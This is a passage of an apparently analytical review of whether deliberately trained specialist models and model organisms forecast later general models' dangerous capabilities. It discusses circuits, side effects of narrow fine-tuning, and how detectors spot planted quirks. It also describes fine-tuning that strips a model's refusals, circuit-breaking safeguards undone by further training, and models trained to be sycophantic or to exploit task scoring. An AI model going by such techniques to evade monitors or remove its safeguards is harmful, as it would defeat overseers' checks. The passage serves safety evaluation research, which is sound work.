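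A model that counts *b* and a model that counts *a* and adds one give the same answer on strings that fit the pattern. But the researchers deliberately built that pattern into the data, and the models were tiny. Real fine-tuning data contain many imperfect patterns, and the experiment can't show how often a large model would adopt one of them.

### How models add numbers

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a pretrained OpenAI model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260. It got 99.74% of unseen sums right. A network of the same design, trained from scratch on only the same sums, got 94.44%.

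The pretrained model used *Fourier features*, parts of its activations that rise and fall in regular waves as a number increases. A wave that repeats every two numbers separates odd from even, and a wave that repeats every ten picks out a last digit. Very long waves give only a number's rough size. In a simplified version of the method, the model would add 27 and 36 like this:

1. The long waves put the total near 60.
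2. The wave of period 2 favours odd totals, because 27 is odd and 36 is even.
3. The wave of period 5 favours totals that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, because 27 leaves 2 and 36 leaves 1.
4. Odd numbers that leave a remainder of 3 all end in 3, so the candidates are 53, 63 and 73. The closest to 60 is 63.

Zhou and colleagues tested this account by filtering out some of the waves. Without the long waves in its MLP blocks, the model got 36% of sums right, and it tended to be wrong by 10, 50 or 100, which leaves the last digit correct. Without the short waves in its attention heads, it got 78% right, and its errors were smaller than 6. The account predicts both patterns of error, so this test is much stronger evidence for it than a probe would be.

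The network trained from scratch had no short waves. It estimated the total's size and was often off by one. The difference came largely from the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a model first uses to represent each token. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch on addition reached 54% accuracy. When the researchers gave it pretrained embeddings and trained everything else from scratch, it reached 100% in all five repetitions.

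Zhou and colleagues also examined two larger models, GPT-J and Phi-2, without fine-tuning them on addition. Given four solved examples in the prompt, both showed wave patterns like those in the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, and most of their errors were multiples of 10. This comes unusually close to comparing a trained-in skill with a natural one. The fine-tuned model and the prompted models appear to add in the same way, while the network trained from scratch does not. The evidence for the prompted models is weaker because it comes from the wave patterns and errors, not from the filtering experiment. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the researchers could see only the errors, all of which were multiples of 10.

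Experiments that train a network from scratch on one narrow task, such as those with strings of zeros and ones or with stars and moons, may therefore make fine-tuned models look more different from general ones than they are.

### What happens to a circuit during fine-tuning

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied *entity tracking*, which means tracking what a text has said about each of several things. They told models which seven objects were in seven boxes, then asked what one box contained. They compared Meta's Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. They found 72 attention heads that were enough for Llama-7B to do the task as well as usual, then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned versions by replacing each remaining head's output with its average.

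| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing further | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (small set of added parameters) | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (all parameters) | 82% | 72% |

Guessing would score 14%, and random sets of 72 heads scored about zero. The heads also did the same things in all four models. Some computed the right object's position in the text, others passed that position on, and a third group used it to retrieve the object.

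To find out why the arithmetic-trained models were better, the researchers copied activations from one model into another while both read the same prompt. Copying only the output of the object-fetching heads from Goat-7B or FLoat-7B raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. This works only if the models encode the information compatibly, so it is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a list of shared heads would be.

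Prakash and colleagues have good evidence for their conclusion that fine-tuning strengthened the existing mechanism, but the mechanism also grew. The original 72 heads alone reach only 72% or 73% accuracy in the arithmetic-trained models. When the researchers searched those models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads, including most of the original ones. The study also covers only one task, entity tracking, which the base model could already do two times out of three. The models improved at it after training on arithmetic, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if fine-tuning had targeted entity tracking itself.

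The type of fine-tuning may affect how much of a circuit survives. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with either RL or SFT, then searched for a circuit in each version of the model, including the original. The circuit after RL kept about 68% of the original circuit's heads, and the circuit after SFT kept about 52%. These figures are high partly because the circuits are large, with the original containing 52% of the model's attention heads. Random sets of heads of the same size as the later circuits would have kept about 51% (RL) and 46% (SFT), so the overlap after SFT is barely above chance. A second search of the same model might not find exactly the same heads. The study covers one small model and one task, so it is suggestive at best.

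*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found circuits that reproduced over 80% of the model's behaviour on most tasks, before and throughout fine-tuning. Researchers can therefore study circuits at every stage, but this result doesn't show that the circuit stays the same.

### Tests across more models

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) follows a circuit through each stage of training in several model families with up to 70 billion parameters. The paper studies models' tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user adds something like "I think the answer is B", which is a bias rather than a skill. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, resetting eight attention heads to their values without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

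The pretrained models already had these heads. When Gupta and colleagues copied the pretrained versions of the heads' weights into the finished models, the bias hardly changed, so later training hadn't created it by rewriting those weights. Later training did affect when the bias appeared. For example, Llama-3.1-8B rarely followed hints in chat format before any chat training, partly because it rarely answered correctly in that format. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints, it followed hints at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples.

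RL then usually made the bias stronger. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the researchers swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions before and after RL. The swap moved the hint's effect 61% to 73% of the way from one version's level to the other's. RL therefore changed how strongly the models used an existing circuit, mainly by changing what the layers just before it attended to.

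The 70-billion-parameter model showed no increase in the bias after RL, but its RL stage had changed the weights 45 times less than the 8-billion-parameter model's had, so this result is poor evidence about large models. The effect was also spread over more attention heads in a 14-billion-parameter model, so circuits confined to a few heads in small models may be more spread out in larger ones. Following a hint also probably takes much less computation than hacking.

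### Reasoning training

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer, and often check their work or go back and try something else. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a base model to do this adds new kinds of reasoning step or teaches it when to use steps it can already perform. They compared nine reasoning models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the base models they came from.

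For each pair, the researchers sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They then found a direction in the base model's activations that nudged it towards each kind. Finally they built a hybrid. The base model wrote the text, and whenever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, its activations determined which direction to add. The measure of success was the share of the gap between the two models that the hybrid closed:

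recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the Qwen2.5-32B base model scored 69.5%, the version trained with RL scored 97.2%, and the hybrid scored 95.5%, recovering 94% of the gain from training. A second reasoning model, trained from the same base by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, scored 97.6%, but its hybrid scored only 78.4%, a recovery of 32%. Across three math tests, recovery averaged about 76% for the RL-trained models and 11% for the SFT-trained models.

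Recovery depended on adding the right directions. It fell to between 20% and 28% when the researchers chose the kinds of step at random in the two RL-trained pairs they checked, and the hybrid did worse than the base model when they used random directions. They steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens in the RL pairs, which leaves little room for the steering to pass on whole answers.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while SFT on a stronger model's reasoning adds new ones. The first conclusion has better support, at least for mathematics. Low recovery after SFT could also mean, as they acknowledge, that they failed to find the right directions. Recovery was higher for larger base models trained by SFT, which suggests that larger models already have more of the steps they could learn from a stronger model. The hybrid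 needs the reasoning model's guidance throughout, so its success does not mean that the base model could have reasoned this well alone.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked more closely at one of the pairs in that study, Llama-3.1-8B and a version trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They studied *backtracking*, in which a model stops and tries another approach, often after writing "wait". They ran the reasoning model's texts through the base model and averaged its activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking. They then subtracted the base model's average activations across the texts to get a direction.

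Adding this direction from the base model to the reasoning model made it backtrack more, about as effectively as adding a direction from the reasoning model. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model already had the representation, and training led the model to use it for backtracking. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' results for the same pair of models, where steering the base model recovered almost nothing.

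Ward and colleagues call their result an existence proof because it concerns one model and only part of whatever triggers backtracking. It is also an example of two models sharing a representation but using it differently, which the convergence hypothesis does not rule out.

RL can also combine existing parts into something new. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a model on simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model first became more reliable at single steps. It then learned valid shortcuts that replaced several steps with one, and solved problems that the pretrained model had rarely solved even with many more attempts. Qwen3-4B did something similar when the researchers trained it to simplify logical circuits. After RL, it could find compressed solutions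 in 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before, and it could use its new shortcuts on a type of problem that training had never required. The researchers identified these strategies from the models' written steps, which are weaker evidence about internal computation than patching.

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the effect of RL depends on what the base model can already do, which would make the two pictures of RL compatible. If the base model sometimes solves the whole problem, RL can make it succeed more often. If it can do every step but rarely puts them together, it has to learn the combination. If it can't do some of the steps, it probably needs other training first. In Qu's tests on small models, RL could fail even when the model reliably did every step, if it never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of supervised practice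 at combining the steps then made large gains possible.

For a dangerous skill, this suggests that a specialist will most closely resemble a later general model when today's base model already succeeds occasionally. The resemblance is less certain when the specialist had to learn a new combination, because general training might produce a different one.

### The missing comparison

Most of these studies compare a model before and after training, and few compare a trained-in skill with the same skill in a later general model. A fine-tuned model has the same layers and heads as the original and starts from its weights, so we would expect the two to have similar circuits. A general model from two years later will probably have a different number of layers and may have a different design. Researchers can't simply copy the output of one of the later model's attention heads into the older model,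 because the older model may have no corresponding head.

Researchers can still compare the methods models use, as Zhou and colleagues did when they looked for the same waves and the same kinds of error in models of different designs. For the bug-finding example, a laboratory could take a fine-tuned model and a later general model that find about the same number of vulnerabilities, then give unsafe functions harmless names without changing what the code does. If activations linked to "unsafe" disappear in the fine-tuned model but not in the general one, the two models rely on different evidence. The laboratory could then use patching to check whether those activations affect each model's answer.

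### When the mechanism matters to a forecast

The mechanism matters most when the target model will face conditions that the test didn't cover. A model that counts the *a*s and adds one is reliably right only for strings that follow the pattern. A forecaster who knew only its score would overestimate what it could do elsewhere.

The internal computation also matters for predicting how long a skill will last. If a trained-in skill depends on a few neurons, a little further training might erase it. A natural skill that draws on much of the model's knowledge will probably be harder to remove, and even if safety training hides it, some fine-tuning may bring it back, as it did with the plot twists. A treatment that easily removes a hacking skill from a specialist model may therefore not work on a general one.

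The way a model performs one skill can also affect whether that skill helps with another. A specialist model that recognises the names of unsafe functions may correctly report that a program has a security hole, but this helps it little in writing an attack, which requires knowing how an outsider's input reaches the hole. A general model that finds the hole by following the input through the program already has that information. Even if both models find 40 holes, using the specialist to forecast how many complete attacks the general model can write could give a number that is much too low.

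Equal behaviour is enough for narrower purposes. How a model gets its scores matters little for forecasting scores on the same kind of program under the same conditions. Someone estimating what criminals could do with a particular fine-tuned model can also measure its success directly. Equal behaviour is also enough for testing a monitor that sees only a model's outputs, provided the specialist's outputs resemble those of the real threat. But a monitor that reads activations might learn to detect the traces that narrow training leaves, and then miss a general model that has the same skill without them.

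## Side effects of deliberate training

Deliberate training can leave traces that could mislead a monitor. It can also affect a model's ordinary answers on tasks unrelated to the trained property. Most of the evidence comes from models trained to have a behaviour, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of writing insecure code, rather than a skill such as hacking.

Whether these side effects also occur when training skills depends on how much of the harm comes from the content of the training data and how much from its form. Insecure code conflicts with what developers have taught a model about being helpful, while data for a skill need not conflict with anything. But both behaviours and skills are often trained on a small, uniform set of short answers, so any harm from that form should affect trained-in skills too.

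### Separating content from form

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares two fine-tuned copies of each of four models, one trained on insecure code and the other on secure code. GPT-4o rated the coherence of their answers to eight open-ended questions on a scale of 0 to 100, with 30 answers per question.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
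|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.7 | 76.7 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3 | 98.8 | 45.6 | 51.2 |

Secure code is harmless, and training on it is close to training an ordinary skill. In Qwen3, this training did at least as much damage as training on insecure code, so the harm must have come from the form of the training. In GPT-4.1, it lowered coherence by only about 4 points, while training on insecure code lowered it by 19, so most of the harm from insecure code came from its content. Training a skill can therefore have side effects too, but their size varies too much between models to assume a standard amount.

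The damage from training a real skill could be smaller or larger than this. The training data are often more varied than a set of false facts about cakes, and if the training uses RL, the model learns from its own answers, which probably changes it less. But a hard skill takes more training than a quirk does, and a longer run could overwrite more of what the model had already learned.

### Losses of ordinary ability

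People who build model organisms have rarely checked whether the training damages the model in other ways. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reviewed eleven earlier projects. All reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none fully measured whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that many released organisms follow instructions less well and have less coherent preferences than the models they came from.

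Training had side effects on some models in AuditBench, a public suite of models with planted behaviours. One model, trained to defer to users, correctly used the separate output block for its reasoning only 56% of the time, down from 100% before the training. Other models had learned their behaviour from invented documents, and in 15.2% of 18,584 answers they mentioned a fictional AI model or laboratory from those documents. In a sample of 300 of these answers, 41% had no connection to the prompt. About half of those also recited the planted behaviour as if it were a documented fact.

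The first result is explained by a design choice. AuditBench trained its models without reasoning because a model that reasons aloud is harder to stop from revealing its secret. Its Qwen models use a custom chat format with no reasoning block, and its main results come from Llama models instead. "Damaged" may also be too strong a word, since most of the released organisms still do well on MMLU. It is fair to describe them as adequate assistants whose planted traits are too conspicuous.

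That defence works better for studies of hidden behaviour than for forecasts of skill. A forecast depends on the model's score, and a model that has stopped reasoning properly will score lower on hard problems, whatever the cause.

A more systematic test comes from Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They asked each model 175 questions, 20 times each, and counted how often it contradicted itself. They chose questions with one clear reading and either high stakes or an obvious good answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Another model sorted the 20 answers into groups that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. The measure of incoherence is the entropy of the groups:

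H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. H is zero if all 20 answers agree and 0.69 nats if they split evenly between two positions. Sixteen ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06. A copy of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code scored 0.89, which is between the values for an even two-way split and an even three-way split. When the researchers asked this model who it was, its 20 answers described five incompatible identities.

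Some fine-tuned models also became worse at school mathematics. GPT-4.1 solved 94% of the problems in GSM8K before fine-tuning. The insecure-code copy solved 78%, and a copy trained to exploit the scoring of a task instead of doing the work solved 74%. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the training answers to include more reasoning, the two models scored 93% and 85% and contradicted themselves less. This suggests that much of the loss probably came from the form of the answers, as seems to have happened in AuditBench, and a laboratory could cause the same loss by teaching a skill through answers without reasoning. Ten of the thirteen fine-tuned models stayed between 93% and 95%, however, so fine-tuning does not always cause this loss.

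The coherence scores call for more caution than the mathematics scores because the researchers decided which questions had an obvious good answer, and their choices tend to match what developers train ordinary models to say. For the models that also lost mathematical ability, the researchers could not tell incoherence from a general loss of competence.

### What the training method changes

Wang and colleagues tested whether a different training method would do less damage. They started with 80 released copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, which other researchers had trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to apply a hidden rule to decisions such as whether to buy a car. At least some of the copies had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", and one of these gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision.

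The researchers measured general chat quality with a standard set of conversations, scored by another model. To measure how natural the reasoning was, they showed a judge worked solutions to math problems and asked which came from the altered model and which from the original. The reasoning counted as fully natural if the judge could do no better than guess. The released copies scored 85.7% of the original's level on chat quality and 46.7% on naturalness of reasoning.

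Wang and colleagues then retrained the models on the same hidden rules with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, instead of giving the model a single answer to reproduce. The retrained models recovered significantly on general knowledge, chat quality and naturalness of reasoning.

A second experiment is more relevant to skill because it tested the models in the field they were trained in. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to give biased answers to medical questions, such as favouring aggressive treatment when the patient is young. Among the models that had properly acquired a bias, those trained with SFT also became considerably worse at general medical questions, while those trained with DPO lost little. On a scale where the original model scores 1, the gap between the two methods was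 0.10 to 0.17, depending on the bias. Someone who used SFT to train a narrow medical skill might therefore wrongly conclude that the model had a poor grasp of medicine.

### Merging back towards the original

Wang and colleagues reduced the damage further by *merging*, which means averaging the altered model's parameters with the original's:

W = (1 − q) × W₀ + q × W_target

W₀ stands for the original parameters, W_target for the parameters after training, and *q* for the share of the change that the merged model keeps. If training moved a parameter from 0.50 to 0.60, a *q* of 0.8 sets it to 0.58. A *q* of 1 leaves the trained model unchanged, and a *q* of 0 restores the original, which has neither the damage nor the planted behaviour.

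Merging is useful because it can reduce the damage more than it reduces the trained behaviour. One model with the age bias gave biased answers at a rate of 0.72 without merging and at about the same rate with a *q* of 0.8. The rate fell below the researchers' minimum only when *q* was 0.6 or less. As *q* fell, medical accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.97 of the original model's level, and naturalness of reasoning rose from 0.91 to 1. Those gains are across the full range of *q*, so the gains at a *q* that keeps the bias may be smaller. For all three biases, merging produced the best combined scores of any method.

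Skills may not survive merging as well as biases do. To give a biased answer, a model only has to prefer one option to another, and 80% of the original change can be enough to produce that preference. To write a working attack, a model has to get many things right at once, and each step back towards the original model may make it fail at some of the harder tasks. Nobody in these studies merged a model that had learned a difficult new skill, so a laboratory that tried it would have to measure the skill at several values of *q*.

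Wang and colleagues count a model as natural if it resembles the original. This definition makes sense for finding unintended damage, but it is a problem for forecasting, because the later general model being forecast will differ from today's original in many ways. Merging makes a specialist more like the model it came from, which brings it closer to the later model only where training had done damage. The researchers also warn that their measures are proxies for realism and that a developer could over-optimise them.

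### Traces inside the model

Side effects can also be visible in a model's activations when its answers look normal. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by Minder, Dumas and colleagues, describes a simple way to find them. The researchers ran 10,000 pieces of unrelated text through a model before and after it was fine-tuned. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two sets of activations, then found which words that average made more likely. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "options". When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations, the model wrote about investments in reply to unrelated prompts.

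Researchers tested this on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that saw the results and could send the models up to five prompts identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. The best agent without the results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict all of them slightly better by always giving words about cakes a higher probability. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that encoded this bias with values from the model before fine-tuning. This made three small models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two of them better at predicting ordinary text.

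If this explanation is right, more uniform training data leave a stronger trace. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. Models that other researchers had adapted to interpret medical, food and satellite images also showed little trace, though the agents could still sometimes identify the field. These models are the study's closest examples of trained-in skills, and the results suggest that a hacking model trained on varied software would have a fainter trace than one trained on many versions of the same bug.

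### The same behaviour by different routes

The traces also depend on the training method. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models, each with about a billion parameters, to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training techniques and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to discover the quirks with four methods that read or alter activations.

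How easily they could do so varied widely between models with equally strong quirks. The ranking of the techniques also changed between quirks and sometimes between base models. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the variation, although the researchers repeated the training for only one quirk. A laboratory that tested a detector only on models made with one technique could therefore reach a conclusion that tests on models made with another would reverse.

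Six of the seven techniques add the quirk after ordinary training is over. The seventh inserts it into the data for the original model's own preference training, so the model learns the quirk along with everything else taught at that stage. For nearly every quirk and model, this technique made the quirk the hardest or second hardest to detect with two of the four detection methods. Szablewski and colleagues expect that quirks learned at still earlier stages would be even harder to detect. A natural capability is an extreme case, because the model picks it up throughout its general training.

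Quirks were also harder to find in models that had learned them from another model's answers. One detection method is an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in models trained on another model's answers. This may be because the second model learns from text in the first model's usual style, without the odd style of the original training documents.

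### Whether unrelated data repairs the damage

Uniform data appear to cause much of the trouble, so one remedy is to mix in unrelated data, as Minder and colleagues recommend. In their models, adding even one unrelated document for every ten on the target subject weakened the traces considerably. But some models, especially a small Llama, also learned less of what the researchers wanted to teach them. Graham and colleagues tried mixing on politically slanted models and found that it restored coherence to normal, though they ran only a few trials.

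The other two studies are less encouraging. Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of quirk data and unrelated data in eight comparisons that used the activation oracle. The quirk became harder to detect in two, easier in two, and neither harder nor easier in four. Wang and colleagues found that mixing in chat data made the reasoning of their medical models less natural in all six comparisons, because the models picked up the style of the added text. After training with one chat collection, 11.1% of their reasoning used bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the original model.

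These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Unrelated data can stop a model from leaning towards one subject and still teach it a new style. For a deliberately trained skill, the best source of unrelated data is probably the developer's own training mix, which should not introduce a new style. Outside researchers can get such data only for models with a published training corpus.

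### Effects on measured skill and on detection

Deliberate training can leave a model worse at following instructions, worse at reasoning and prone to contradicting itself. These side effects make the trained capability look weaker than the same capability arising naturally. The gap should be largest on long tasks. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, and a general model carries out each one correctly 99% of the time. It would complete the attack in 82% of attempts. If side effects reduce the reliability of a model trained for hacking to 95% per step, it would complete the attack in 36% of attempts, even if it knows just as much about hacking. A forecast based on the specialized model's score would underestimate the general model. On a test of short, separate questions, the two models would differ by only 4 percentage points.

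As a side effect, narrow training may weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. A specialist model that attempts every task can outscore an equally skilled general model that refuses half of them. In that case, the specialist's score is a better measure of what the general model could do than the general model's own score, though not of what it would do.

Leaked training text, a distinctive style and strong activation traces make a deliberately trained capability look easier to detect. A general model that learned to hack from a broad corpus probably lacks all three, so a detector's success rate on specialist models is likely to overestimate its success rate on general ones.

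Damage from training can also hide a model's quirks. The *logit lens* reads a model by converting activations partway through it into the words they make most likely. Among 19 of the models with harmless quirks, Wang and colleagues found that this method revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). The results for their own medical models were less consistent. The method revealed more about a racial bias in models that had kept more medical accuracy, but less about a gender bias in models that had kept more chat quality. These are only correlations, but they mean that a specialised model isn't always easier to read.

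A laboratory can measure much of this by training a control model. The control for the bug-finding specialist would train on the same number of programs, in the same format and with equally long answers, but the questions would be harmless ones about what each program does. If the control also becomes worse at following instructions, the format caused the decline, and the specialist's hacking score is probably too low. If a detector also flags the control, the detector is responding to narrow training on code, not to hacking skill.

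## Specially trained models compared with stronger general models

A control model shows how much damage deliberate training did, but to learn whether a specially trained model predicts what general models will do, researchers have to give it and a stronger general model the same tests. They have done this in biology, cybersecurity and persuasion. In biology and persuasion, targeted training brought weaker models close to good general ones but never clearly ahead of the best. In cybersecurity, it achieved almost nothing, and general models passed the same kind of test within months.

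### How OpenAI imitated a well-funded attacker

In August 2025 OpenAI published the parameters of gpt-oss, a reasoning model that anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to estimate the most harm someone could do with it. They trained the larger version, with 120 billion parameters, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

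The researchers assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise, good RL software, the ability to collect training data in a dangerous field, and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. They also assumed this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate the attacker, they used OpenAI's most effective RL methods, which few real attackers could match.

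One round of RL rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering scores on general benchmarks. Further RL trained the model on tasks from a dangerous field, with a web browser for biology or a browser and computer terminal for cybersecurity.

The main comparison was with o3, a stronger OpenAI reasoning model whose parameters are private. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, so that a gap in scores would reflect ability, not willingness to answer. For cybersecurity, they used the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" on its risk scale in both fields. In biology, a model is rated High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat.

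### Biology: roughly level with the general model

Wallace and colleagues used four internal tests and also compared the trained gpt-oss with three open models from other developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | What it covers | Trained gpt-oss against o3 | Trained gpt-oss against the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Know-how that specialists rarely write down (multiple choice) | One point ahead | About level with Kimi K2 |
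| ProtocolQA | Faults in published laboratory protocols | Behind | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | Behind | Too close to separate |
| TroubleshootingBench | Faults in unpublished protocols that experts had used | Behind | Significantly ahead |

A one-point lead on a multiple-choice test means little. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. The trained model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The trained model was therefore level with o3 or somewhat behind it, depending on the test.

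Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the trained gpt-oss model's improvement to the removal of refusals and to the browser, and little of it was new biological skill. On Gryphon Free Response, for instance, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version passed the expert baseline of roughly 20%. Reading that rise as a gain in knowledge would be a serious mistake. The trained model was weakest at finding faults in protocols, and it still fell short of the experts after the researchers built a dataset for that task. Asking it each question many times and taking the most common answer didn't help either.

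The other open models received no such training, and the researchers did not give them the same tools. The comparison therefore errs toward overstating the danger of releasing gpt-oss. Suppose the trained gpt-oss scores 60 and an untrained rival scores 57, so that gpt-oss appears to be three points more dangerous. If the same training would raise the rival to 62, an attacker already has a better option and gpt-oss adds no danger. When the researchers tested the released gpt-oss without a browser, which is closer to how they tested the rivals, at least one other open model scored at or near its level on most of the tests.

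The same asymmetry makes it hard to tell from the results how much the training achieved, because the gap between a specially trained model and one without that training also depends on the quality of the starting model. The study compares a weaker model that had special training with o3, a stronger model that didn't. Forecasters need that comparison, but it doesn't show how capable o3 could have become if someone with access to its parameters had trained it in the same way.

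OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, a later general model, includes results on several of the same tests (a system card is a developer's account of a model's safety tests). SecureBio evaluated versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, eight months after the gpt-oss study. On ProtocolQA, GPT-5.5 and the other general models in the comparison still scored below the expert baseline of 54%. On Tacit Knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80% if refused questions are left out, and the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored just above it, at 81.67%.

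Other evidence on GPT-5.5 is mixed. SecureBio found that it beat all the human expert scores on tests of biological knowledge and was among the best models on them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found no broad increase in security-relevant biological ability over a version of GPT-5 that did not refuse requests. General progress was thus slow on the kind of practical troubleshooting that targeted training had also done little to improve, and the specialist model's failure there was a fair guide to how later general models would perform.

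In biology, targeted training lagged slightly behind progress in general models. The specially trained model was no better on average than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High capability level in biology. By the time of the gpt-oss study, OpenAI was already treating another general model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

### Whether fine-tuning can restore filtered knowledge

The attacker in the gpt-oss study started with a model trained on less biology than usual, because OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. If fine-tuning can't make up for the missing knowledge, tests of a specialist built on such a model will underestimate what a later general model trained on fuller data can do.

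O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For another, a filter discarded any document containing two or more terms from a list of technical terms, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. A third model had the same filter in pretraining and a more selective one in the last stage of training, where a small language model rechecked documents the word list had caught.

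The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge without containing it. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options and was scored on the probability it assigned to each answer. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

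O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models remained resistant to this training after 10,000 updates, whereas a few hundred updates or fewer had undone earlier safeguards. One earlier safeguard, *circuit breaking*, trains a finished model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal activations. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles restored the dangerous knowledge in models protected this way, but had no such effect on the filtered models.

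That contrast is some of the clearest evidence that bringing out a skill a model already has is different from teaching it a new one. Circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in the model, and almost any further training can bring it out. The filtered models had never learned it, so fine-tuning had to teach it with much less text than pretraining would have provided. If the discarded documents were of average length, they came to about 42 billion tokens, nearly 140 times as many as the attack used. Many of them were harmless, since the word list caught a lot of ordinary science, but the difference in scale is still large.

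O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 10,000 updates is a lot, since anyone who can run a hundred can cheaply run thousands more. They expect finding good data to be harder, and note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. A stronger attack might have succeeded, so their result is only a lower limit on what an attacker could recover.

OpenAI's own evidence, however, suggests that halving the biology data in gpt-oss's training made little difference. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, whose training had not cut biology data in the same way. The two did about equally well on general benchmarks. After the same training to stop them from refusing requests, they also did about equally well in biology. The researchers suggested that an attacker might gain little by restoring the missing data.

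The amount of training data removed could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a model needs to see a fact 100 times to learn it. If the corpus mentions the fact 1,000 times, the model learns it a tenth of the way through training. With half the mentions, it learns the fact a fifth of the way through, and the difference is undetectable by the end. If a filter leaves only five mentions, the model never learns it. Michaud, Liu and colleagues' account of scaling suggests the same inverse relation between frequency and learning time.

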